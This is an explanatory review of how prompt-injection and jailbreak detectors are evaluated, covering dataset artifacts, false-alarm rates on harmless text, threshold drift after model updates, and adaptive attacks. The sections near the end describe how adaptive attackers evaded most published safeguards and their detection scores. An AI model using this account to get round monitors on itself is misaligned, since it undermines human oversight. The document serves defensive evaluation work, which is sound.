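Researchers who test intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for attacks, met the same problem more than 20 years ago. In 1998 and 1999 the US military research agency DARPA funded comparisons of these systems. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the comparisons on simulated traffic because real traffic contains private emails and passwords. For the 1999 comparison, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types on a test network that imitated a small government site (*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*). Two of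 the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that systems could learn what normal traffic looked like (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*).

McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the evaluators had published little about how they validated the data. Outsiders could not tell whether the simulated traffic resembled real traffic closely enough to produce realistic false alarms.

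*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) tested for construction artifacts with a detector so simple that it shouldn't have worked. The detector checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection, and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in training. The best version used the third byte of the sender's IP address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the best systems in the 1999 evaluation, which detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch.

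The detector worked because the simulated background traffic varied too little. In the attack-free weeks, connections came from just 29 outside addresses, so an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack. A real university server that Mahoney and Chan monitored received connections from 24,924 addresses. Its visitors also used 807 browsers and other programs, compared with five in the simulation, and some sent requests with misspelled headers. When Mahoney and Chan mixed traffic from this server into the training and test data, the same detector detected no attacks and raised no false alarms.

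Another artifact was in a packet's "time to live", a counter that routers reduce as they pass the packet on. In many attacks the counter was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the simulation generated the attacks on a different physical machine. A detector could use this difference to detect these attacks without examining anything the attacker did.

The mixed data couldn't give a realistic detection rate, because its real traffic came from one server and its attacks were still simulated, but it was enough to discredit the original rate. The address artifact was in the harmless traffic, so inspecting only the attacks would not have revealed it. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, describe the original data as still widely used despite its known artifacts.

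Newer network benchmarks have related problems. *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?* (Huang and Yang, 2026) audited 14 benchmarks for classifying encrypted traffic, where a program must infer, for example, which app or website produced a connection it can't read. For some benchmarks, the builders ran an app or visited a site and gave every connection in that session the same label, even if the connection itself contained no evidence for it. For others, they kept only connections that reveal their own label, for example through an unencrypted server name. None of the 14 benchmarks lets researchers count the connections that existed before filtering.

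Identifiers that remain in the published data can act as artifacts. In the CipherSpectrum benchmark, a rule that uses only the server name reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 95%, compared with 2% for guessing. In another benchmark, using the destination address alone gave 62%, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

Huang and Yang also calculated the highest balanced accuracy possible with a given set of features. If two connections look identical but have different labels, no classifier that uses only those features can get both right. The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose 20 of a dataset's 100 attacks and 10 of its 100 harmless messages consist only of the word "hello". The best rule flags "hello", which gets every attack right but only 90 of the harmless messages, so the ceiling is (100% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 95%. A higher score means something is wrong,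 for example that the detector has access to information outside the text.

When Huang and Yang used only features such as packet sizes and directions, the ceilings were between 0.56 and 0.76 on the public benchmarks where connections inherited a session's label. Labeling every contest entry in an attack dataset as an attack carries the same risk of wrong labels, because some entries may be greetings or tests.

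### Long prompts and long conversations

Sometimes the training or test data lacks a condition found in deployment. Most of the attacks described so far fit into one short message, but people also give models whole code repositories and hold long conversations with them. Kramár and colleagues tested how well their Gemini probes detected cyberattack requests in these longer inputs. They had trained most of the probes on short prompts and some synthetic conversations, but on no long prompts.

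| Detector | Short attacks caught | Long-prompt attacks caught | Multi-turn attacks caught | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 86.3% | 0.9% | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 90.0% | 12.1% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 91.4% | 97.0% | 73.8% | 1.2% |
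| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 91.4% | 93.9% | 86.5% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the detectors' scores are all within about five points of each other. On long prompts, the linear probe catches almost nothing because it averages evidence over the whole prompt. The long harmless prompts had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that length, a 90-token request for malware contributes only about one ten-thousandth of the probe's average. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but not enough to make up for the length of the prompt.

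Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long training data. It averages scores over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so a dangerous passage counts the same however much text surrounds it. But taking the highest score can also cause false positives, because a long harmless prompt has more passages that might score high. One similar probe caught every long-prompt attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

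Kramár and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, but the rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of such attacks in the test. A developer who tested only single messages would not have found this weakness.

The long and multi-turn tests are synthetic too. To make the long attacks, Kramár and colleagues placed a harmful request at the start of a large body of code, at the end, or just before the last repository. They built the long harmless prompts similarly from real coding requests, but placed these only at the start or end. A probe could therefore have learned to use position as a clue, but only if it saw long prompts in training. A real attacker might spread the request over several files, and these tests don't measure how well a ten-token window would detect that.

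### Checking a dataset for artifacts

Holding out whole datasets is the most direct check, provided the held-out data is really separate. For example, Fomin merged the Gandalf prompts into Mosscap because he had given both the same password instruction. In a dataset that recombines instructions and carriers, an evaluator should also keep each instruction and each carrier on one side of the split. BIPIA reuses each instruction many times, so a random split would put most instructions on both sides.

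Even separate datasets can resemble each other. When Fomin held out either AdvBench or HarmBench but kept the other in the training data, the probe caught an average of 71.1% of the harmful requests in the held-out dataset. When he held out both, it caught 44.6%. The second figure is a better guide to how the probe would handle a type of attack missing from the training data. Fomin warns that if the datasets in a collection share methods, leaving out one at a time will underestimate the gap in deployment.

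An evaluator can apply the same idea to harmless text. Kramár and colleagues trained on user traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another.

Attacks also change over time, and a random split lets a detector train on attacks newer than the ones it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Under cross-validation, which mixes the years, two published malware detectors had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

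The ranking of the detectors also changed. The detector that fell to 0.32 had the best published scores, but a third detector, based on deep learning, held up best over the two test years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

Pendlebury and colleagues also require malicious and harmless items to come from the same period. When they used different periods, the scores were 0.77 and 0.65, well above the realistic ones, even though the test malware was newer than the training malware. A detector could tell the items apart by signs of an app's age, such as calls to recently added Android functions. Fomin pairs old Enron emails with recent contest attacks, which carries the same risk. An evaluator could reduce it by using recent harmless emails.

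Training a classifier to predict each example's source is an easy check to run before any of this, and Fomin recommends it. High accuracy is worrying when the sources also have very different shares of attacks. High accuracy alone doesn't prove a problem, because datasets may differ for good reasons, such as covering different kinds of attack. An evaluator can measure the difference in attack shares by calculating the score for always guessing each source's more common label. In Fomin's collection that score is about 90%, higher than the 81.8% accuracy his Llama probe achieved on datasets it hadn't seen.

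The last check is to measure how well trivial features detect attacks by themselves, as Mahoney and Chan did with a single byte. For prompts, these features might be length, language, the number of line breaks, or whether the text begins with "Subject:". If length alone gives an AUC of 0.90, a detector that scores 0.95 may have learned little else. The evaluator can then retest the detector on attacks and harmless messages of similar length. Length could still be a legitimate clue if real attacks also tend to be longer than ordinary messages, but checking this requires traffic from the product.

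## Harmless traffic, thresholds and false alarms

A detector that flagged every message would catch 100% of the attacks in any dataset, real or synthetic, but nobody would want to use it. Milder over-flagging is easy to miss in a benchmark report, and an evaluator can see it only by also running the detector on harmless text, called the benign baseline. A poorly chosen baseline can make a detector look better than it is, as much as easy attacks can. If the attacks are all requests for weapons and the harmless examples are all questions about gardening, even a poor detector can tell them apart.

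### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave three guard models 100 harmful requests, 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 hard harmless requests from a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. They sent each request twice, once as text and once as a picture of the same words. The table shows how many of each 100 the guards blocked.

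| Guard | Request sent as | Harmful | Hard harmless | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text. When the request was in a picture, they received only a fixed sentence telling the model to answer the question in the image, so they let everything through. The three columns together show that neither guard was distinguishing harmful pictures from harmless ones. The harmful column alone could be read as poor recognition of harmful pictures, and the harmless columns alone as a perfect record on false alarms. Counting refusals by the whole system would also have hidden the failure, because one of the models behind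 the guards refused 91 of the 100 harmful pictures on its own.

In the text rows, the choice of harmless requests determines which guard looks better. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate puts WildGuard ahead of Llama Guard 3 by 87 points to 80 with ordinary harmless requests, but behind by 22 to 71 with hard ones. Both comparisons use the same attacks.

Fomin's comparison of detectors includes a near relative of the one that flags everything. Deepset's prompt-injection classifier caught 99.8% of harmful requests and over 99.9% of indirect prompt injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless text. ProtectAI's classifier, which uses the same base model, flagged only 4.2% of harmless text, but it caught 8% of the indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. (Its developers built it to find injections, so the zero is less damning than it looks.)

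The language model judge that caught 93% of indirect injections in Fomin's test had the same fault. Instructed to act as a security analyst, it flagged 40.6% of the prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Because it flagged almost every email, the 93% is little evidence that it could tell which emails contained injections.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

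An average false-alarm rate over all harmless text can hide large differences between types of text. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a false-alarm rate of 6.8% over five harmless datasets, each held out of training in turn, but the rate varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 4.9% |
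| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron | Emails | 17.4% |

Enron emails made up about a quarter of the harmless items but over 60% of the false alarms. With the same probe and threshold, an operator monitoring email should expect a false-alarm rate nearer 17% than 7%, while one running a trivia bot might see well under 1%.

Email is probably hard for detectors because ordinary emails are full of instructions. "Please send me the figures by Friday" is a request to the reader in a document that someone other than the user wrote, and so is an indirect prompt injection. An injection differs because it works against the user or comes from someone with no right to direct the model, but the text may not show either.

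Writing about security can also cause false alarms. An article that explains prompt injection usually quotes an example, so it contains the words that a detector was trained to flag. The surrounding explanation shows a human reader that the quotation is only an example, but a detector that scores short passages separately may score the quotation without the explanation. Labeling such an article harmless is also debatable, because some models might follow the quoted instruction. These articles are rare in most traffic but would be common at a company that researches AI security.

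In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a dataset called NotInject to measure how much individual words contribute to false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then selected those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed the words that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of the remaining words, and people checked the results.

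Four open-source injection detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. Li and Liu also show that ProtectAI's classifier treated "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection, with most of its attention on the word "ignore". Because the dataset contains no attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%, so their description of 50% accuracy as random guessing is slightly misleading. Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject partly because it rarely flags anything as an injection, and its accuracy on real injections was poor.

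Newer guards make fewer of these mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests in which the worst, IBM's Granite model, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the first group and 3.5% of the second, and ShieldGemma flagged none in either. But these are general moderation models, and the four that did badly in 2024 were dedicated injection detectors, so the results don't establish that injection detectors have improved. The counts are also small (Granite's 10.6% is 12 of 113 sentences).

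Li and Liu reduced the problem in their own detector, InjecGuard, by feeding it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that raised an alarm revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens and added them to the training data.

Nobody knows what share of real traffic resembles NotInject, so an error rate on it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate in deployment. NotInject's sentences, like NodeSyn's queries, are designed to find faults.

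Long inputs cause false alarms in detectors other than the Gemini probes. *PIShield* (2025) compared detectors on harmless text and found that three of them (DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker) had extremely high false-alarm rates on datasets of long documents.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. They sometimes test a new diagnostic on one group of people known to have a disease and another group known to be well. Neither group includes the patients a doctor is unsure about, who are the people the test is for. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the first group as "the sickest of the sick" and the second as the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, which inflates the detection rate, and very healthy people have few other conditions that might cause a false positive, which lowers the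 false-alarm rate.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) looked for such effects in 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately overestimated performance about threefold, compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

The threefold overestimate in Lijmer and colleagues' comparison refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, not accuracy. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease, divided by the odds in someone without it. A test that detects 80% of cases has odds of 4 to 1 among the sick. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, its odds among the healthy are 1 to 9, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. Tripling the ratio to 108 at the same false-alarm rate would raise the detection rate from 80% to about 92%, which is a large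 error but smaller than "threefold" suggests.

By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3's diagnostic odds ratio on text is about 38 with the hard harmless requests and about 422 with the ordinary ones, an elevenfold difference. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, and the hard requests are much harder than typical traffic. Still, the choice of harmless examples can matter as much for guard models as it does for medical tests.

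Lijmer and colleagues also found that studies that didn't describe the population they tested overestimated performance by a factor of 1.4. A benchmark report that gives a false-alarm rate without describing the harmless text omits the same kind of information.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* later supported the general finding. It found consistent evidence that separate recruitment distorts results, and that such biases usually affect the detection rate more than the false-alarm rate. Easy attacks can therefore still distort an evaluation even after its benign baseline is improved.

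The bias isn't inevitable, however. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, then repeated the analysis without the four that had recruited separate controls. The results barely changed, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in the remaining five. These assays look for the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium, which people with other back problems don't have. The results on emails and trigger words suggest that text detectors have no equally distinctive marker to look for.

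Recruiting the two groups separately also means that the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to include, so the study can't show how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that this is the probability a doctor wants. The equivalent for a detector is precision, and a test set that is half attacks can't measure it either.

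### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose that 8 web pages in every million contain an attack, roughly what one survey of the web found. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Fomin measured for PromptGuard 2. In a million pages, the detector will catch 8 × 0.90 ≈ 7 attacks and flag 999,992 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 harmless pages. Its precision is 7.2 ÷ 4,007, or about 0.2%.

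In general,

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

The table keeps the detector the same and changes only how common attacks are.

| Prevalence | Attacks caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 3,600 | 96.2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 3,960 | 69.4% |
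| 0.1% | 900 | 3,996 | 18.4% |
| 8 per million | 7 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless pages, more than 99 in 100 of this detector's alarms would be correct, but after release fewer than 1 in 500 would be.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 1999, under the name "base-rate fallacy". In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) apply it to prompt injection and conclude that a usable detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate.

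How low the false-alarm rate must be depends on what happens after an alarm. At a rate of 0.4%, people who spend a minute reviewing each alarm would work about 67 hours per million pages to find seven attacks. For half the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be about 7 per million, more than 500 times lower. If the system instead skips any page that raises an alarm, losing 1 harmless page in 250 may be acceptable. But if an agent reads 50 harmless pages for one task and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%.

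A false alarm does the least harm when it only triggers a closer check. A detector that uses little compute can then flag a few percent of all traffic without bothering anyone, provided that the more compute-intensive detector checking the flagged traffic is very precise.

### Detection at very low false-alarm rates

Jacob and colleagues therefore compared detectors at thresholds that allow false-alarm rates of 1% or less. At its default threshold of 0.5, the first version of Meta's PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in their benchmark and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but detection fell to 12.8%. In Meta's own test, PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Differences in both the attacks and the harmless text could explain the gap.

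The table shows results for several detectors, including one that Jacob and colleagues trained themselves.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% | Detection at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
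| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues point out that PromptGuard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. PromptGuard catches more at 0.1% and fewer again at 0.05%, so a developer has to know what false-alarm rate is acceptable for a product before choosing between them. The zeros for ProtectAI's detector at the lowest rate mean that no usable threshold was strict enough to keep false alarms that low.

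PromptShield does much better than the other detectors, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same benchmark. The training and test portions use different datasets and different phrases to introduce the injections, but they share the same basic attack templates. Even with this advantage, PromptShield's detection rate falls by half when the false positive rate is lowered from 1% to 0.05%. If 8 in every million pages contained an attack, the 0.05% setting would catch about 4 of them and raise 500 false alarms.

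These figures may also be optimistic for two reasons. Jacob and colleagues set each threshold using the test data itself, which an operator can't do, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate data. They also removed toxic messages from one of their chatbot conversation datasets to avoid confusing jailbreaks with injections. By their definition, a jailbreak that a user types into a chatbot is "benign" because it contains no injection. A deployed detector would still encounter such messages, which are probably among the most likely to cause false alarms.

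Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. The test had about 24,000 items, so a rate of 0.05% corresponds to at most 12 false alarms, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change the threshold. Even if a detector raises no alarms on n harmless items, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 7 per million would take more than 400,000 harmless examples, all representative of the product's traffic.

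### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless text may give a different rate on another. Jacob and colleagues tested this with two kinds of traffic. In application traffic, a program combines its own instructions with outside data, such as a document to summarize, and the data can contain an injection. In chat traffic, users type to the model directly and have no reason to inject instructions into their own messages, so every alarm is false. A detector built into one application checks only application traffic, but a company that screens everything sent to its models checks both.

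They set thresholds on application traffic and counted false alarms on chat.

| Target on application traffic | Result on chat, detector trained on both | Result on chat, detector trained on application traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

When the detector was trained without chat data, its false-alarm rate at the strictest setting was more than six times the target. Adding chat to the training data brought the rate much closer to the target, but the detector then caught fewer attacks in application traffic.

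A threshold can also stop working when the traffic stays the same, because probes read a model's activations, and those change whenever the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold for 1% false alarms, and then ran the same probe and threshold on the next version, for 18 combinations of update and dataset.

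The false-alarm rate at least doubled after eight of the nine model updates in the first group. In the second group of nine, it doubled after two and fell by more than half after one. Most updates in the first group replaced a base model with its instruction-following version, which few operators would probably do with a safeguard already running. The groups also differed in how the model received the prompts, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the contrast to the type of update.

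The largest increase came from such a change to Mistral-7B, which raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12% but lowered the AUC only from 0.917 to 0.911. AUC depends on the order of the scores, which can stay the same when many scores rise above the threshold. For example, suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, an attack scores 6, and the threshold is 5. If an update adds 3 to every score, the attack still ranks first and the AUC is still perfect, but two of the harmless prompts now reach the threshold.

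The same update raised the detection rate from 39.6% to 79.1%. A developer who reran only the attack half of the benchmark would have thought the probe had improved enormously. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to restore a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate fell to 35.1%, slightly worse than before the update.

The update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct was the one case that went the other way. The false-alarm rate dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier value and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC again hardly changed. This is the more dangerous failure because unnoticed attacks, unlike false alarms, don't draw complaints from users.

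The problem is easy to find and fix if an operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold and scores them again after every update. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUC identified 1.9%. Resetting the threshold on those prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in each of the nine cases in the first group.

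The reset needs suitable prompts but no new labels. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a similar reset restored the rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold, so stored trivia questions won't correct a threshold for email.

### Flag rates in production

Anthropic has published some of the few available figures from production traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports how much production traffic four versions refused.

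| System | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the third, they set the larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. All three systems refused a smaller share of production traffic than their WildChat target. For the third, some of that reduction is automatic, because an exchange has to look suspicious to both classifiers. That doesn't explain the second system's rate of 0.038%, which is well under half the target. WildChat may contain more text that resembles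 a request for help with weapons than Anthropic's own traffic does.

The 0.05% for the last system, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, comes from a different exercise. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it scored live traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and together they flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

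They compare this with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in 2025. The new design does not explain the whole reduction, because the first system in the table also has separate input and output classifiers, like the original, and it refused only 0.073%. Changes in thresholds, training data or traffic could account for much of the difference.

All of these percentages are flag rates. A flag rate is the share of all traffic that a detector flags, rightly or wrongly, and it combines three quantities:

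flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges. If none of the traffic is an attack, all 500 are false alarms and the false-alarm rate is 0.05%. If there are 400 attacks per million and the detector catches 90% of them, 360 flags are correct and 140 are false, so the false-alarm rate is 0.014%. The flag rate alone doesn't show which case applies, but it does mean that the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05% if attacks are rare.

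Cunningham and colleagues describe the lower flag rate as an improvement in false positives. That is probably right, since few people ask Claude for help with nerve agents, but confirming it would require labeling the flagged exchanges. The 0.1% target on WildChat is also a flag rate, so if any of the flagged conversations contain real attempts to get dangerous information, the actual false-alarm rate at that threshold is below 0.1%.

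The flag rate does not guarantee any minimum level of detection. A detector that missed every attack could flag the same 500 exchanges per million, and an operator could halve the flag rate by raising the threshold and letting more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues rely on red-teaming for evidence that their system still catches attacks.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate classifiers and found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A microbiologist could see far more than 1 in 2,000 requests refused, while someone who uses Claude to plan dinners may never see a refusal.

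## Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

In a static test, the evaluator fixes the attacks before choosing the safeguard, so the detection rate is an average over a mixture of attacks that does not depend on the detector. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguard. If the detector blocks one kind of message and misses another, the attacker stops sending the first kind, and the mixture shifts towards attacks the detector misses.

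Attackers who adapt can make a benchmark improvement useless in practice. In the earlier example with jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, raising jailbreak detection from 95% to 99% would lift the benchmark score from 84% to 87.2%, but an attacker who sends only injections would get through as often as before. That attacker could get through more often by looking for injections that the detector scores just below its threshold.

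Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem years ago. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Many of them shared a weakness, and attacks designed around it got past seven. Static tests are still common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark for injection detectors, explicitly excludes attackers who use feedback.

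### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published safeguards for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim against the whole protected system. For each safeguard, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, let it adapt to the system's responses, and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attackers were automated, and others were people in a contest with over 500 participants.

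Four of the safeguards were detectors, which Nasr and colleagues tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain injections. The table shows the results for an automated attacker when the detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth column counts only cases where the attacker succeeded.

| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
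|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Google Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of static attacks, so a static test would already have shown that they were weak. A static test would have overstated PIGuard's protection the most. It also resisted the adaptive attacker best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate.

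An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and also works on the model, so the attack success rate isn't just 100% minus the detection rate. No static attack succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even without a detector, so the 0% success rate with each of the four detectors gives no information about the detectors. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

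The automated attacker saw the detector's score after each attempt, an advantage many real attackers lack. The contestants had less information and didn't know whether a safeguard was present, but they still got past every safeguard they faced.

Three of the other safeguards train the model itself to resist attacks. One of them, Meta SecAlign, is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive attack. The contest emails in LLMail-Inject fell in between, at 32%. In Nasr and colleagues' own comparison with the original Llama model, the training cut static attack success from 35% to 5%, but adaptive attack success only from 100% to 96%. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of attempts from 14 to 37.

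### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

A later comparison found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded the most successful attack of each kind against each safeguard. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The three safeguards that did best against static attacks also did worse against adaptive ones.

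| Safeguard | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The two columns cover different cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take much more computing. They chose those 40 because at least one static attack had already worked on them against the unprotected model. Attacks would probably succeed more often on such cases even if the attacker didn't adapt. The attack success rate on the unprotected model rose by 11 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of cases and stronger attacks contribute. PIGuard's 44-point rise is much larger, but running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have been a better check.

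The adaptive attackers in this study also weren't very strong. Even without a safeguard, the best of them failed on 17 of the 40 cases, although a static attack had worked on each one. PIGuard's 50% is therefore not an upper limit on what attackers could achieve.

In another adaptive test, reported in *CausalArmor* (2026), PIGuard reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 5.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 55%. Attack success rates in the three adaptive tests of PIGuard were 71%, 50% and 6%. The models, tasks and attackers all differed, so an adaptive score needs as much description of its test conditions as a static one.

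### When an adaptive attack fails

The best evidence that a detector can withstand adaptation comes from *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the text. On AgentDojo's static attacks, with GPT-4.1 as the detector, it missed 0.13% of contaminated items and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones, and no attack succeeded.

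Shi and colleagues then used AgentVigil, an automated adaptive attack method, to tune one set of attacks against agents with no safeguard and another against agents protected by PromptArmor. They tested both sets on both kinds of agent.

| Attacks tuned against | Success on unprotected agents | Share missed by PromptArmor | Success on protected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agents | 70.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
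| Agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

At most 0.34% of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor, which is an excellent result if the attacker was strong. The third column gives some reason to doubt that it was. Tuning an attack against a detector should help it evade that detector, but PromptArmor missed a smaller share of the attacks tuned against it. The tuned attacks were also much weaker against unprotected agents. A test with one adaptive method can't show whether PromptArmor has few weaknesses or AgentVigil wasn't good enough to find them.

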